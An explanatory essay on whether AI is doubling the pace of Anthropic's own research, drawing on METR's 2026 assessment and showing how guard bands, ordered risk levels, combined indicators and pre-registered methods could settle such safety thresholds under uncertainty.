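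METR then investigated the question from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic's invitation, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings on his blog, thezvi. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is that the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

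METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff numbers and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR admits that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

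Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that he shared many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report assessing Anthropic against its own policy.

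Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that a later filing said Anthropic had crossed it, based on both the current pace and what the company expected from its next models. Anthropic was still evaluating how to respond.

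### Other explanations of the speed-up

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos, one of the models behind the steeper trend, came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, according to Rodriguez. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying of Mythos that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, and that it had interviewed the researchers to confirm this. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. But the models available by October 2026 were much better research assistants than those that preceded Mythos, so AI could have become the main cause by then.

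Anthropic may also have been catching up. Ramez Naam compared Mythos with other companies' models and found that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead, and that the field as a whole had not accelerated. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, raises another possibility, that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks than for the ones Epoch AI uses.

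METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and Rodriguez reports that nearly every version gave a result of around two. Economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to undermine it, but ended up convinced. Safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, but his reply won't do much to persuade sceptics while the main reasons remain redacted.

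### What "twice as fast" refers to

If METR had unlimited test results and Anthropic had redacted nothing, the interval around 1.9 would shrink and the cause of the speed-up might become clear, but Anthropic would still have to decide which quantity had to double.

The threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's baseline is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR notes that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. If the proper baseline were 20% higher than METR's, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

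In August, Anthropic instead compared the pace of work with what it would be *without AI*. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress without AI might have slowed to, say, 80% of its earlier rate. A company moving at 1.7 times its earlier rate would then be moving at 1.7 / 0.8, or about 2.1, times the rate without AI, which would put it above the line only on the August comparison.

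The second condition is also open to interpretation. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the rule required AI alone to double the pace, it would not apply at that share until the total pace reached 2.25 times the old one. Cotra's summary requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, which is a much easier condition to meet.

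People can also mean how fast researchers work rather than how fast AI progresses. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Cotra shows how they could still be consistent with progress that is only twice as fast. Better models come from both more computing power and better methods, so if only methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to roughly ten because discoveries get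 harder, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

The intervals on an index like the AECI depend partly on the curve its designers assume, and other scales would give very different measures of progress. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, explains a doubling in the pace of progress with an index that gains 15 points in one year and 30 in the next. Suppose that every five points on that index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. A horizon of 10 minutes would grow to 80 minutes after the first year and 5,120 after the second. The second year's gain would be twice the first in index points but 72 times the first in minutes.

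Even if the index had gained only 15 points again, the gain in minutes would have been eight times as large as the year before. Under a rule written in minutes, steady progress would therefore count as a large acceleration. Anthropic could remove this ambiguity by naming the AECI in the rule, but it would then need a reason to think that doubling the rise in AECI points makes AI research dangerous.

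### How engineers decide near a limit

Engineers often have to give a yes-or-no answer from an uncertain measurement. JCGM 106, published in 2012, gives guidance on this for *conformity assessment*, which means checking whether something meets a requirement. It separates the limit that the product must meet from the limit that the measured value must meet. The gap between them is called a *guard band*.

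Suppose toys may contain at most 90 parts per million of lead, and a laboratory measures 88 in one toy, give or take 5. Under *simple acceptance*, the toy passes because 88 is below 90. With a guard band of 5, a toy passes only if its result is 85 or lower, so this one fails. The guard band helps protect children from toys with too much lead, but manufacturers may have some safe toys rejected.

A guard band can also protect the other party. In one of JCGM's examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only for readings above about 107 km/h. Raising this threshold reduces the number of drivers ticketed wrongly but lets more speeding drivers go, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires a more precise instrument.

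Under simple acceptance, METR's 1.9 is below 2 and Anthropic passes. To apply a guard band, we can work with the logarithm of the speed-up, because it is a ratio. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard uncertainties wide if errors follow a bell curve, so the standard uncertainty is

u = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.16.

If Anthropic may be wrong 5% of the time when it concludes that it is below the line, the highest estimate that passes is

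2 / e^(1.645u) ≈ 1.54.

Multiplying by the same factor instead of dividing gives the estimate needed to be 95% sure that Anthropic has crossed the line. METR didn't call its wider range of 1.3 to 3 a 95% interval, but treating it as one gives the second row:

| Uncertainty | Confidently below the line | Confidently above the line |
|---|---|---|
| AECI interval (1.5–2.8) | Under 1.54 | Over 2.60 |
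| METR's wider range (1.3–3) | Under 1.41 | Over 2.84 |

The 1.9 is well inside the undecided zone in both rows, as is the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5, before METR added newer, unreleased models to the data. A rule that required Anthropic to act unless it was confident the number was below the line would therefore have required action before METR published anything. Ord's 1.4 would pass, though only narrowly with the wider range.

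These figures are based on the assumptions that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is only roughly true of the published interval, and that they are proportionally as large at 1.5 as at 1.9. They also depend on there being no other evidence about the speed-up, and on 5% being the right chance of error to accept. The right chance depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If missing a real crossing would be 19 times as bad as adopting the safeguards too early, Anthropic should act whenever the chance that it has crossed the threshold is above 5%.

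Guard bands reward good evidence. If Anthropic helped evaluators halve the uncertainty, the highest passing estimate would rise from 1.54 to about 1.75. But a company could get the same benefit by understating its uncertainty.

A guard band can also allow for an unclear definition, as long as someone can list the reasonable definitions and calculate how much their results differ. Changing the baseline moved the estimate from 1.9 to 1.6, which a wider band could cover. But changing from index points to minutes turned a doubling into a 72-fold increase. No usable guard band covers that, so someone has to give reasons for choosing one scale over the other.

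### Ordered levels and stated probabilities

A rule can avoid ratios by using ordered levels, such as low, medium and high. People who can't agree whether research is 1.6 or 2.4 times as fast may still agree that the danger is greater than it was last year. Anthropic already rates its risks this way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and kept automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

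The second rating shows a weakness of levels, since the label stayed the same while the confidence behind it fell. Someone also has to decide where "low" ends, and that boundary can be as disputed as any number. A company may also leave the next level undefined. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing the detailed warning signs it had originally promised for the fourth. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy included capability thresholds for the fourth. A company can also revise a number, but outsiders would easily notice a limit changing from 2 to 3.

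A developer can state its *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. For example, it might accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The grading involved judgement, but a few harsh marks are unlikely to explain low scores for all twelve companies.

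Stelling and colleagues argue that a company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance for risk even if the company never states one, but that outsiders can't easily examine an unstated tolerance. They recommend turning the tolerance into measurable warning signs, each paired with a required level of protection and a safety margin.

However, a precise tolerance is of limited use when nobody can estimate the risk precisely. If one group of experts puts the yearly chance of the accident at 1 in 3,000 and another at 1 in 30,000, the company can't tell whether it meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. The human and simulated experts in the cyberattack model differed by even more, over a factor of ten. If the company stated its tolerance, it would at least have to reveal which experts it believed.

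### Several indicators or the worst plausible value

METR considered interviews, surveys, computing records and the redacted evidence as well as the AECI. With several indicators, one bad test is less likely to decide the matter, and evaluators can give little weight to poor evidence such as the staff polls. But they can also disagree about the weights. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's assessment, includes the team's admission that it still had considerable internal disagreements after seeing the evidence.

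A company can limit this discretion by deciding in advance how to combine the indicators. Suppose there are three, with independent errors. Each has a 70% chance of detecting a real crossing and a 10% chance of a false alarm:

| Rule | Detects a real crossing | Gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 34% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 78% | 2.8% |
| Any one is enough | 97% | 27% |

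The two-of-three rule does better than any single indicator on both measures. The improvement would be smaller with real indicators, because tests of the same models tend to share errors.

A more cautious company could act on the worst plausible value. METR wouldn't be surprised by a rate near 3, so under this rule Anthropic should treat the line as crossed. The rule is simple and suits irreversible harms. It also doesn't reward a company for withholding evidence from evaluators, because less evidence widens the range of plausible values.

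A rule based on the worst plausible value can also require action almost all the time. If the AECI's upper limit is always about 1.47 times the estimate, as it was in November, any estimate above about 1.36, including Ord's, would trigger the safeguards. The worst plausible value also depends on who decides what is plausible, and a 99% interval would trigger the safeguards at even lower estimates. For some capabilities, nobody has a good upper limit. AISI's test on a simulated company network, for example, showed only the least that the models could do.

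### Who chooses the method

All these rules leave choices about baselines, benchmarks, intervals and experts. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall warn that companies may make such choices to get the classification they want, which they call "risk hacking". The EU AI Act gives companies an opportunity to do this, because it treats AI systems in certain sensitive areas as high-risk but lets a company opt out of that classification if it judges that its system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method in the Commission's guidance for calculating the risk, and they fear that companies will use this freedom to escape regulation.

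Companies can do this without falsifying anything. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Both statements can be true, but "less than 2" sounds comfortably below the threshold, while 1.97 is indistinguishable from 2 with data this uncertain. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This isn't proof of risk hacking, and a company trying to hide its speed would have been unwise to give METR eleven weeks inside the company. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, built the index, reported the result and decided which evidence the public could see.

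These choices may have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published safety frameworks, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write rules vague enough that they can't clearly break them.

Regulators could prescribe one method for every company. That would prevent a company from picking the most flattering baseline, but companies know their systems best, and a fixed method can go out of date within months, as Anthropic's tests did when its models became too capable for them. As a compromise, each company could publish its baseline, index and decision rule before seeing the results, and get an outside evaluator's approval for any later change. Californian policymakers seem resigned to some imprecision. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good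 AI policy report* quotes a state working group's draft, which calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools to implement policy".
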